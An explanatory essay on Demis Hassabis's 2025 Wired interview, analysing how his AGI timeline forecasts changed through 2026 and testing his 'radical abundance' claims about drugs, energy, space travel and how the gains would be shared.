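# Demis Hassabis's June 2025 Wired interview on AGI and "radical abundance"

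## The interview and its forecast of human-level AI

In early June 2025 the technology magazine Wired published an interview with Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. Hassabis put even odds on AI matching the human mind within five to ten years. He hoped this would lead to cures for terrible diseases, new sources of energy and an age of plenty that he called "radical abundance". The interviewer was Steven Levy, Wired's editor at large, who has written about computing since the 1980s and wrote a history of Google. They also discussed jobs, space travel and whether rich societies share what they already have. The quotations here come from two press accounts, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025, in Fortune) and *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins,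 in Futurism).

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game designer, then a neuroscientist. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins. His 2010 business plan for investors was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a May 2026 talk at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026), he said that the first step had always meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that "everything else" had meant the big questions of science and medicine. Burleigh reports that he told Wired the company was "dead on track" to possibly finish the first step in the next five to ten years.

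AGI has no agreed meaning, so a forecast of it depends on the definition used. Hassabis means a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He explained in the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript of a public conversation that February, that he uses the brain as the standard because it is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. A program that writes better code than any engineer but can't learn anything new once its training ends would not meet this standard. Nor would one that wins gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but makes mistakes on a simple problem posed in an odd way, which was Hassabis's complaint about the systems available at the time of the conversation. The press accounts of the Wired interview described AGI more loosely. Burleigh wrote of algorithms "just as smart as humans", and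 anyone who takes that for the forecast will think AGI has arrived well before Hassabis does.

### Even odds of what?

Wilkins gives the forecast as a "50 percent chance" of AGI within the next five to ten years. Hassabis could have meant 50 percent by 2030 or 50 percent by 2035, which are quite different forecasts.

To see how much the two readings differ, suppose that AGI has the same chance p of arriving each year until it does. The chance that n years pass without it is then (1 − p)^n. If the even odds are for 2035, (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p is about 6.7 percent and the chance of AGI by 2030 is only 29 percent. If they are for 2030, (1 − p)^5 = 0.5, so p is about 12.9 percent and the chance by 2035 is 75 percent. Which year he meant therefore matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to plan for AGI this decade.

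A constant yearly chance is a simplification that Hassabis would probably not accept, since he has long thought that progress may speed up. If the chance rises over time instead, the two readings are even further apart, because 29 percent becomes a maximum and 75 percent a minimum.

The better evidence favours 2030 as Hassabis's estimate for AGI. He appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*#475*, 2025) on 23 July, seven weeks after the interview. A transcript of one clip, *Timeline for AGI*, has the heading "2030 with 50% chance", and the host opens by citing Hassabis's estimate of AGI by 2030. Fortune's headline also gave the early date, but it omitted the odds and so presented an even chance as a plain prediction.

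Whichever date he meant, no single outcome can prove Hassabis's 50 percent forecast right or wrong. If AGI arrives in 2029, a forecaster who said 90 percent will have given that outcome 1.8 times the probability Hassabis did, and one who said 10 percent a fifth as much. His forecast will rank between theirs whether or not AGI arrives. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters earn trust in their 50 percent estimates by making many and seeing about half come true. Hassabis has made one such forecast repeatedly, which at least makes it possible to examine how he revised it.

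### How the date moved

In May 2023 Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). At a briefing on 17 March 2025 he said five to ten years, according to SAN's *AI matching human intelligence ‘five to ten years away’*, and he gave Wired the same forecast in June. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reports that the obstacle he saw in March was moving from games to the real world. AI could plan inside the closed world of a game such as Go, but nobody yet knew how quickly that skill would carry over.

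Hassabis's forecast was fairly cautious for the head of an AI laboratory. The Decoder grouped him with Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI researcher and a well-known sceptic of short timelines. It also noted that the median user of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI by 2030.

The range hardly changed for the rest of 2025. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, which seems to summarize the same conversation as Axios' December article *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025), still gives five to ten years, with a high bar for what counts as AGI. Because the range stayed the same, the forecast dates moved later as the months passed. A constant yearly chance of AGI would produce this pattern, since a year without AGI would leave the expected wait unchanged. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he said "five to eight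 years", according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). This brought the upper end of the forecast closer but put the lower end in 2031.

His forecast shifted most in the spring. In April he called AGI within five years very likely and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). At Stanford in May he predicted AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year. Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, from the same month, reports that he said four years or sooner, with 2029 now a possibility. His reasons were that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had started to work, and that he had become more confident the industry had found the right technical path. In a July essay on the risks of AI, he wrote that AGI was "only a few short years away".

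On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Google announced the change in a post by Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The restructuring followed model delays and a string of prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis himself said, in ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development.

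Hassabis gave his shortest forecast for AGI, two to three years, in an October Wall Street Journal profile. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

| When he spoke | What he said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | a few years, maybe within a decade | by 2033 |
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
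| June 2025 (Wired) | 50 percent in five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| February 2026 | five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis's forecast for human-level AI went from "five to ten" years in June 2025 to "two to three" in October 2026, but sixteen months of that difference is elapsed time. The near end of his range moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, which is less than two years, while the far end moved from 2035 to 2029, nearly six. So the change is mostly that he stopped believing in the later dates. He gave no probability in October, but if he meant even odds somewhere between two and three years out, the yearly chance is now between 21 and 29 percent, compared with 6.7 to 12.9 percent in June 2025.

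There are reasons both to doubt and to trust the revised forecast. Hassabis told Axios that some of his language that spring was deliberately "a little bit provocative", because he wanted governments and economists to move faster. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers were far too certain, and suggested that motives such as raising money might lie behind some of the messaging. The same suspicion applies to him, since Alphabet also sells AI. However, he kept to five to ten years through 2025, and in February 2026 the earliest date he gave was later than the one he had given Wired, which suggests he wasn't seeking headlines. 澎湃新闻 cites the progress of Isomorphic Labs, his drug-design company, as one ground for the October date. This seems weak, because the company builds on AlphaFold, which Hassabis himself describes as a specialised system, and success with a specialised system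 is little evidence of progress towards a general one.

### Did he lower the bar?

Hassabis doesn't appear to have brought his AGI forecast closer by loosening his definition of AGI. In March 2025, The Decoder quoted him describing a system that can exhibit "all the complicated capabilities that humans can", where "complicated" is probably a mishearing of "cognitive". In February 2026 he told an audience at the Indian Institute of Science that his definition had never changed. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he warns against AGI as a marketing term and says of the human abilities it must have, "And I mean all." The October reports give the same definition. Only his oldest forecast, from May 2023, is less safe to compare with the others, because he also spoke then of "very capable, very general systems", and a system could be both of those things and still fall short of AGI.

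Still, the word "all" leaves a lot to judgement. Hassabis thinks the hardest part is having a new idea, and he has a test for it. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* he asks whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go, and whether it could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. The second question became what he calls the Einstein test, in which an AI system is trained only on what people knew before a certain year to see whether it reaches Einstein's physics on its own.

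Reports differ on the cutoff year and the theory. On the July 2025 podcast, Hassabis suggested a cutoff of 1900. The transcript of 17 February 2026 gives 1911, with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as the theory to be discovered. It dates Einstein's discovery to 1950, plainly a slip for 1915. Asia Business Daily (2026) reported the same two dates, 1911 and 1915, that month, and Kanchwala repeats them in October. But InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), also about the October profile, gives a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, dates that version to February, but the February transcript contradicts this. The safest conclusion is that Hassabis proposed a 1900 cutoff in July 2025 and the 1911 test in February 2026. He may also have used the 1901 version, but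 the evidence for it is two reports from October.

The cutoff year changes what the machine has to discover. With a cutoff of 1900, its training data would include Maxwell's equations and the failed attempts to detect the ether, but it would have to discover special relativity. A 1911 cutoff would add special relativity and Einstein's 1907 insight that a person in free fall feels no weight. The machine would still have to develop a full theory of gravity, which took Einstein another four years and much help with the geometry.

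Neither version would be easy to run fairly. The training text would have to exclude every later sentence that hints at the answer. Current models also learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, so a model might fail because it had too little training data, not because it lacked imagination. The test is also an imperfect measure of AGI, since nearly every human would fail it and a machine that passed might still be unable to do things any adult can.

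### AGI within a year

Wilkins thought the whole forecast was hype. He argued against Hassabis's claim that people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030 by asking readers to imagine that the industry built AGI within the next year, "which most experts agree is wildly far-fetched". By Hassabis's definition of AGI, Wilkins was right to doubt that it would arrive by mid-2026, because in May 2026 Hassabis was still predicting it for 2030.

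He was right, though by less than he probably expected. In 2026 people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, which had not been in dispute a year earlier. On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, released the model GPT-6 Astra and announced that humanity had entered the age of AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked how many years away AGI was and answered that he thought it was now. 程 reports both remarks and says Huang quickly added that the chance of a swarm of AI agents building a company like Nvidia was still zero. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, called it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

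Wilkins's supporting evidence has held up less well than his one-year claim. He cited an Apple paper to suggest that the big companies were wildly exaggerating what their "reasoning" models could do. By late 2026, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics and doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Hassabis had described the start of this to Axios in May as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents were making engineers much more productive but the systems weren't yet improving on their own.

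None of this meets Hassabis's definition. According to heise online, he said that solving an equation or a conjecture isn't enough, because he wants a machine that comes up with groundbreaking conjectures. But his company has become vaguer and more optimistic about what is missing. In February 2026 he named true creativity, continued learning, long-term planning and consistency. According to the September essay launching DeepMind's new institute, which he co-directs, current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to be ..."

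Hassabis's forecast to the Wall Street Journal that human-level AI would arrive soon is easier to check than the 50 percent chance he gave Wired. If AI systems still fail at basic tasks after October 2029, the Journal forecast will look too early, but the Wired forecast will still have been reasonable.

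## How AI is supposed to produce abundance

In Hassabis's account, AGI leads to radical abundance through science. Burleigh quotes the main claims from the Wired interview, and he repeated most of them at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation published that February as Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). Put together, they make a chain of four steps:

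1. AGI solves "root-node problems", such as curing diseases, lengthening lives and finding new energy sources. This assumes that a shortage of intelligence is what mainly holds these problems back, more than a shortage of money, experiments or time.
2. People build the solutions and spread them. This assumes that hospitals, factories, regulators and power grids can keep up.
3. Scarcity eases. This assumes that most of what people lack is something that better science and cheaper energy can supply.
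4. People use the new energy to travel to the stars. This assumes that energy is the main thing keeping them at home.

Hassabis attached a condition to all this ("If everything goes well"), and some steps could succeed while others fail. AI could transform medicine without lowering the price of housing, for example. He said a lot about the first and last steps but very little about the second, where most of the difficulty lies.

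### An older phrase

Long before Hassabis used the phrase "radical abundance", K. Eric Drexler, an engineer often called the father of nanotechnology, made it the title of a book. *Radical Abundance* (Drexler, 2013) predicted that "atomically precise manufacturing", which builds products by putting atoms in exact positions, would soon make far more of what people want at a lower cost. The raw materials would be common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen, according to The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space*. In a talk about the book at the Oxford Martin School, Drexler imagined high-performance solar arrays that cost no more than cardboard and aluminium foil.

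Hassabis was using the phrase "radical abundance" by April 2025, two months before the Wired interview, when CBS News explained it as the elimination of scarcity. It is unclear whether he got it from Drexler. The two men expect similar results, since Publishers Weekly's review of Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* also lists medicine and the environment among the things Drexler thought would improve. But Drexler expected abundance to come from a new way of making things, while Hassabis expects it to come from a new way of discovering things. So Drexler had an answer to the second step, a machine that turns cheap atoms into nearly any product, while Hassabis has to rely on ordinary factories unless AGI invents something better. Nobody has built Drexler's machine in the thirteen years since his book came out, which is a reason for caution about claims that abundance will arrive soon.

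### What makes a problem a root node

Hassabis explains the idea best in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. He pictures knowledge as a tree in which solving certain problems opens new branches of research. Protein folding was one such problem, and he also mentions fusion, weather, materials design and mathematics. He looks for three features in a problem suited to today's AI methods: an enormous space of possible answers, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn which answers are plausible, and a clear score to aim for.

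Protein folding had all three. A protein is a string of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does in the body. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, so no computer can check them all. But biologists had spent thirty or forty years working out about 150,000 structures in the laboratory, which was just about enough for AlphaFold to learn the patterns. AlphaFold then predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science in a year. DeepMind and a partner institute put the predictions in a free database, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* that more than 3 million researchers now use AlphaFold.

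This record is the best evidence for the first step. It comes from a specialised system, so some of the promised abundance might not need AGI.

However, the root-node problems Hassabis listed for Wired, such as curing diseases and lengthening lives, are benefits people hope will follow from solving root-node problems. They also lack the features that made protein folding solvable, because there is no collection of Alzheimer's cures to train a model on comparable to the 150,000 protein structures available to AlphaFold. AGI might not need one, since human scientists make discoveries from far less data than AlphaFold had, and by Hassabis's definition AGI could do whatever they can. But he told Manyika that for the next decade or so human experts will come up with the hypotheses, with AI as a tool that makes them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. That is hard to reconcile with even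 odds on AGI within five to ten years, since he would expect AGI to come up with its own hypotheses.

### From a protein to a medicine

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold's success by developing drugs, and he still runs it. Knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of developing a drug. Chemists also need a molecule that attaches firmly enough to the right place on the protein and does no harm elsewhere in the body.

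The company has made progress on the first two of these. Its drug design engine, IsoDDE, predicts where a molecule will sit on a protein and how tightly it will bind. On the test cases least like its training data, it got the position right about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3 (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). The gap was smaller on more familiar structures. These are the company's own results, and because the tool is wrong about half the time on the hardest cases, its predictions still need to be checked in a laboratory.

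Lichtenberg reports that Hassabis thinks drug discovery can become "1,000 times more efficient" by moving from the laboratory to the computer. In the transcript, Hassabis makes a narrower claim, that searching for candidates on a computer is "hundreds, thousands of times more efficient" than searching in a wet lab, where people work with real chemicals and cells. He said the lab would still be used to check the results, and that human trials would still have to follow. He had been less careful on CBS, where he said that it takes ten years and billions of dollars to "design just one drug" and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. In the Fortune interview, the same ten years run from understanding a disease target to having a drug ready for sale, and most of that time isn't spent on design.

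In January 2025 Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs from Isomorphic Labs in clinical trials by the end of that year, according to Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025). Later that year Clinical Trials Arena reported that the company was "staffing up" to give its drugs to the first patients. The year ended without a trial, and in January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, as Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports. He later told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" about 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which come before human testing, according to Quartz (2026). This is possible, but it doesn't fit well with the report that the company was hiring staff to begin treating patients.

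He had described the new target more loosely to Fortune, saying that if the preclinical work on some cancer drugs succeeded, the company would hopefully "start going towards clinical trials" by the end of the year.

When Isomorphic announced on 17 November 2026 that it had raised another $5 billion, it had yet to move any drug candidate into clinical trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026) cited positive preclinical results "setting the stage for clinical entry", but did not provide data, name the first drug or give a date for the first dose. A trial now looks unlikely to start before the new year. This does not seem to have deterred investors. The company's two funding rounds in 2026 were the largest in biotech that year, according to Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*.

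A delay of a year or so is ordinary in drug development and is little evidence of whether the drugs will work. It matters more for Hassabis's argument that DeepMind cracked protein folding in 2020 and, six years later, the company he set up to exploit it hasn't tested a drug on a person. Solving a root-node problem does open new lines of research, but people still have to carry them out.

### How much faster can the whole process get?

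A process with several stages can't go faster than its slowest stages allow. If f is the share of the total time that a new tool affects, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that share, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. For example, a hypothetical drug might need 4 years for discovery and 8 for trials, approval and manufacturing. If AI made discovery 1,000 times faster, the drug would arrive in about 8 years instead of 12, making the whole process about 1.5 times faster.

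Most of that gain comes from making discovery the first 10 times faster, which would bring the total down to 8.4 years. Going from 10 times to 1,000 times would save less than five more months, while halving the other 8 years would save four years. Faster trials would therefore do much more to bring cures sooner than a further improvement in the search for molecules.

Hassabis's defenders can reply that AI will speed up the trials too. It could pick patients who are more likely to respond, spot early signs that a drug is working, or plan the manufacturing while the trial is still running. If AI made discovery almost instant and also cut the remaining 8 years to 4, the whole process would be 3 times as fast instead of 1.5 times. Isomorphic is spending some of its new funding on what it calls "AI-first" clinical development, and Hassabis hopes eventually to simulate a whole cell, starting with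 something simple such as yeast. These are still plans, though. AlphaFold 3 models interactions between pairs of molecules, while simulating a cell would involve long cascades of such interactions.

Some waiting is also hard to eliminate, however intelligent the AI is. To find out whether a drug helps people live longer, researchers have to wait to see how long people live, unless an early marker reliably predicts it, and proving that a marker is reliable also takes years. This makes longer lifespans the slowest to achieve of the goals Hassabis named to Wired.

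The better reply is that abundance depends on how many drugs arrive, while the formula measures only how long one drug takes. Isomorphic had about 17 programmes under way in early 2026 and plans to have hundreds. Running them in parallel could give patients many more new drugs each year, even if each one took just as long. Fewer failures would also help. Hassabis puts the success rate of drug development at about 10 percent, which means ten attempts for every drug that reaches the market. Raising it to 20 percent would halve the number of attempts per drug and much of the cost.

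Whether AI raises the success rate is still an open question. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that few AI drugs have reached trials, and that those that have tend to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1, though the advantage might not last. There is good reason to expect it to shrink, because phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a well-designed molecule should do well at that. Later phases test whether the drug treats the disease, which also depends on whether the scientists picked the right target. Verge Genomics, for example, used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug didn't get past an early trial. Other companies are further along than Isomorphic. Insilico Medicine already had drugs in trials in China in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

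### What would free energy make cheap?

Energy matters to Hassabis's argument because almost everything people make or move uses it. But free energy can lower the cost of an existing product by at most energy's share of that cost. If energy accounts for 10 percent of the cost of a chair, including the energy used to produce the wood and deliver the chair, free energy makes the chair at most 10 percent cheaper.

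Aluminium is close to the best case for free electricity, because smelting it takes so much power, roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. Suppose a smelter pays $50 per megawatt-hour and spends $2,000 to make a tonne (illustrative round numbers). Electricity is then $700 of that, or 35 percent, and making it free would cut the total to $1,300. But a drinks can contains only about 13 grams of aluminium, so the saving is about 0.9 cents on a drink that sells for a dollar. Most of the price covers other things, such as labour, transport, shop rent and profit, which free electricity wouldn't do much to reduce.

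This calculation is a little unfair to Hassabis, because it covers only things people already make. Very cheap energy would also make it worthwhile to do things that now use too much energy, such as pulling carbon dioxide out of the air or turning it into fuel. These might matter more than cheaper cans, but they would need enormous amounts of new equipment, so they also depend on the second step of the chain.

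A new energy source wouldn't be free. Sunlight costs nothing, but people still pay for the panels, land, batteries and grids needed to use it. Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, would have the same problem because its fuel costs little compared with the reactor. Drexler's solar arrays, priced like cardboard, were meant to reduce the cost of the equipment itself. To do the same, AI would have to make power plants cheaper to build as well as find new ways to run them.

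AI has helped with parts of this. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers showed that an AI system could control the magnets that hold the superheated gas inside an experimental fusion reactor. In 2023 DeepMind published predictions of 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising candidates for new materials. Both problems have the features Hassabis looks for, a huge space to search and a clear way to score the results. But no fusion plant supplies a power grid yet, and before a predicted crystal can be used in batteries, someone has to make it, test it and find a way to produce it by the tonne. Hassabis himself was tentative about energy in the Fortune interview, saying AI would "maybe help with fusion, or solar, or optimal batteries".

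### To the stars, beginning in 2030

The most widely mocked part of the Wired interview was about space. After describing an era in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", Hassabis said, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." Burleigh quotes this in full, but the headline above her article says he predicts we'll "colonize the galaxy" in 2030, and the photo caption says that 2030 "will be" this era. Both leave out the word "begin", which makes the start of the era sound like its completion. They also leave out that he was describing what should follow if AGI arrives and everything goes well.

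Wilkins kept the word "starting" in his own headline but ignores it in his main objection. He points out that Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is more than four light-years away, so even a ship that left in 2026 at the speed of light couldn't get there by 2030. This is true, but Hassabis didn't claim that people would reach another star by 2030, and a ship that set off that year and arrived centuries later would still count as a start.

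The distance does show how big the fourth step is. The Voyager 1 probe, moving at about 17 kilometres per second, would need roughly 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip would take about 42 years. But even with a perfect engine and no braking at the other end, getting a 1,000-tonne ship (a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station) to that speed would take about 4.5 × 10^20 joules, roughly 70 percent of the energy the whole world uses in a year. Hassabis is right that travelling to the stars would need abundant energy, but it would also need a ship that can keep people alive for decades.

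The 2030 date fits badly with his other statements. It is at the early end of his own forecast for AGI, which leaves no time for AGI to solve problems or for anyone to build the solutions. In the Fortune interview, he put "a new golden era of discovery" 10 to 15 years away, or 2036 to 2041, and people exploring the galaxy only after that. He also said "done right" and "That's what I hope", but Lichtenberg left out both qualifications and reported the remark as a prediction. He told Manyika he hoped people would be discussing radical abundance in 2050.

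In another conversation, published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If that revolution took about a century, a change ten times faster would take about a decade, so AGI in 2030 would produce its results around 2040. This agrees with what he told Fortune, so it is fairer to judge him against a forecast of 2036 to 2041.

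Even this later date leaves little time to change medicine, which he said "won't look like it does today". If AGI arrived in 2030 and discovered drugs instantly, the first would reach patients in 2038, after the 8 years of trials and manufacturing in the example above. Some could arrive before 2041. But for new drugs to change medicine by 2036, they would have to enter trials by about 2028, before he expected AGI to exist, or the trials would have to get much shorter.

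## Whether abundance would be shared and make people less selfish

In the Wired interview, Levy questioned whether people would share medicine and energy even if AI made them plentiful. According to Wilkins, Levy said there was already "unbelievable abundance in the Western world, but we don't distribute it fairly". Hassabis admitted that people have not been good at collaborating. As an example, he said people are destroying natural habitats partly because saving them would take sacrifices they don't want to make.

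This concedes most of Levy's point, but it also contains the start of a reply. If people refuse to cooperate because they would have to give up too much, cheap energy and better technology might make them more willing. Two months later, Hassabis told the Guardian that AGI should bring incredible productivity and therefore prosperity, as quoted in PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*. He said society would have to make sure "it gets distributed fairly, but that's more of a political question". If that happened, he said, people might live for the first time in a world where "things don't have to be zero-sum", meaning that one side could gain without another losing.

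Productivity is the only part of this that Hassabis comes close to predicting. He makes fair distribution a condition, and by "don't have to be" he means that people could stop fighting over things, not that they will. His statement is therefore consistent with the rich keeping nearly everything.

Hassabis says he is optimistic because humans are "infinitely adaptable". *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) quotes him from the same interview as saying that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, and that people now live in modern civilisation. This is decent evidence that people will cope with AGI, but poor evidence that they will share the abundance, because Levy was complaining about the same modern civilisation that people have adapted to.

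### When cooperation gets cheap

Protecting habitats is already a non-zero-sum problem, since everyone could gain from it. Suppose ten countries each have a forest. A country that protects its forest gives up 5 units of value, and every country, including that one, gains 1. If all ten protect their forests, each gives up 5, gains 10 and ends up 5 ahead. But whatever the others do, a country that protects its own forest gives up 5 to gain 1, leaving it 4 worse off than if it hadn't. If each country decides on that basis, none protects its forest and all ten miss out on the gain of 5.

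If new technology cuts the cost of protection from 5 to 0.5, each country gains 0.5 by protecting its own forest. All of them therefore do it without becoming any less selfish, and each ends up 9.5 ahead.

This is the best version of Hassabis's argument, because it doesn't require human nature to change. Something like it has happened with solar power, which many people now buy because it is cheap. But the cost has to fall a long way. If it fell only to 2, each country would still lose 1 by acting alone, so it would refuse. Forests are a harder case than electricity, because people clear them mainly to farm the land. AI can't make more land, though it could help farmers grow more on the land they have.

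The argument is a weaker answer to Levy's complaint. A rich person who pays more tax so that others can have better housing gets little of it back, and AGI wouldn't change that.

Some goods spread without anyone being generous because copies cost almost nothing. DeepMind's free database of protein structures is one. Medicines often cost little to copy too, but patents let companies charge far more than the drugs cost to make. For example, the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi went on sale in the United States in 2013 at $84,000 for a twelve-week course. Isomorphic Labs has investors to repay, so its drugs seem more likely to be priced like Sovaldi than given away like the database, at least until the patents run out.

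### Twice as much, shared differently

Other goods, called positional goods, can't become plentiful at all because people value them for their rank or exclusivity. Examples include status and a house in the best location. AI might build a million more houses, but only a few could be in that location.

A small example shows how positional goods and the ownership of capital interact. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year. Workers earn 60, and the owners of capital (companies, land, machines and software) receive 40. AI then doubles output to 200, but machines do more of the work, so the workers' share falls from 60 percent to 40 percent. Both groups spend a tenth of their income on homes in the best locations. The number of these homes is fixed, so each group's share of them equals its share of income.

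| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 80 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 120 |
| Workers' share of the best homes | 60% | 40% |

If other prices stay the same, the workers can buy a third more food, clothes and medicine, but they have a third fewer of the best homes. Both optimists and pessimists about AI could cite this economy to support their views.

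Hassabis's defenders can reasonably reply that if the government moved 40 units from the owners to the workers, the workers would have 120 and the owners 80, twice what each group started with. No policy could have done that without growth. But by this stage the 200 units already exist, so every unit the workers receive comes from the owners, who would give up a third of their income. Even with abundance, dividing what has grown is zero-sum, although growth itself is not. Owners might accept the transfer if they compare the result with their old income, but they will probably fight it if they compare it with what they could keep.

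The more output grows, the less the workers' share matters for ordinary goods. If workers start with 60 percent of output and it is multiplied by g, they come out ahead as long as they keep more than 60/g percent. That is 30 percent if output doubles and 6 percent if it grows tenfold. With tenfold growth, it is hard to imagine an economy so unequal that ordinary people can't afford more than before. But with 6 percent of the income, they would also have only 6 percent of the best homes. Political influence is positional too, since one group can't have more of it without another having less. If money buys influence, a group with 6 percent of the income may struggle to keep even that share of income.

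### Who would own it?

The Guardian asked how people could avoid surrendering their economic power to whoever controls such an AI. Hassabis called this one of the biggest things to figure out, but then assumed it had been solved and moved on to another problem, asking, "let's say we get radical abundance" and distribute it well, "what happens next?" PC Gamer called this a redirection, which seems fair.

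James Hughes, a longtime advocate of using technology for egalitarian ends, thinks the central question is who controls it. Hughes (2026) argues that without democratic mobilisation and regulation, innovation "inevitably concentrates power" and worsens inequality. He made the argument in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, an address to a London conference that was not a reply to Hassabis. He criticises the left for offering working people stagnation while billionaires promise them infinite energy and long lives, and he wants public control of the same technologies. "Inevitably" is too strong, since mobile phones reached most of the world's poor without much of a democratic struggle. But phone makers needed the poor as customers, while the owners of an AI that can do nearly all work might not need other people very much.

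Hassabis and Hughes agree that distribution is political but disagree about when the politics has to happen. In Hassabis's account, AGI creates the abundance and then society decides how to share it. Hughes would reply that if a few companies own everything that produces the abundance, they will have a great deal of power over that decision.

Economists have worked out part of the problem in more detail, although they weren't answering Hassabis either. Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that even if many well-paying jobs remain after AGI, the share of income going to capital could rise greatly, and inequality could rise with it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, add that the shift erodes the traditional tax base. Suppose the government in the example above taxes wages at 25 percent and capital not at all. Its revenue rises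 from 15 units to 20 but falls from 15 percent of output to 10 percent, while more people need its help.

Governments could share the gains by taxing capital, but a tax on the ordinary return to an investment discourages people from investing. Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax economic rents, which are returns beyond what was needed to get someone to invest. Taxing these causes no loss of efficiency. If an AI company would have built its system for a profit of $10 billion and makes $100 billion, then in principle the government could tax the other $90 billion and the company would still have built it. In practice, perhaps only the company knows the minimum profit it needed, and it has an incentive to overstate it.

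Wilkins asked more bluntly why the technology barons don't use their vast fortunes to bring about radical abundance themselves. One answer is that their fortunes are too small. A fortune of $200 billion, shared among eight billion people, would give each person a single payment of $25. Nor can money buy a cure for Alzheimer's disease, since none exists. But people still die for lack of vaccines and mosquito nets that money could buy. Wilkins is therefore wrong that the rich could provide abundance today but right to doubt that they would share it, which is a problem for anyone who expects abundance to lead to sharing.

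### Better jobs, or fewer

Most people get their share of what the economy produces by working, so the argument about distribution depends largely on jobs. Burleigh reports that when Wired asked about jobs, Hassabis said that new technology generally creates new ones that "are actually better", and that AI tools would make people almost "a little bit superhuman". He also thought people would want to keep some work for humans, such as nursing. He said nobody would want a robot nurse because human empathy is part of the care.

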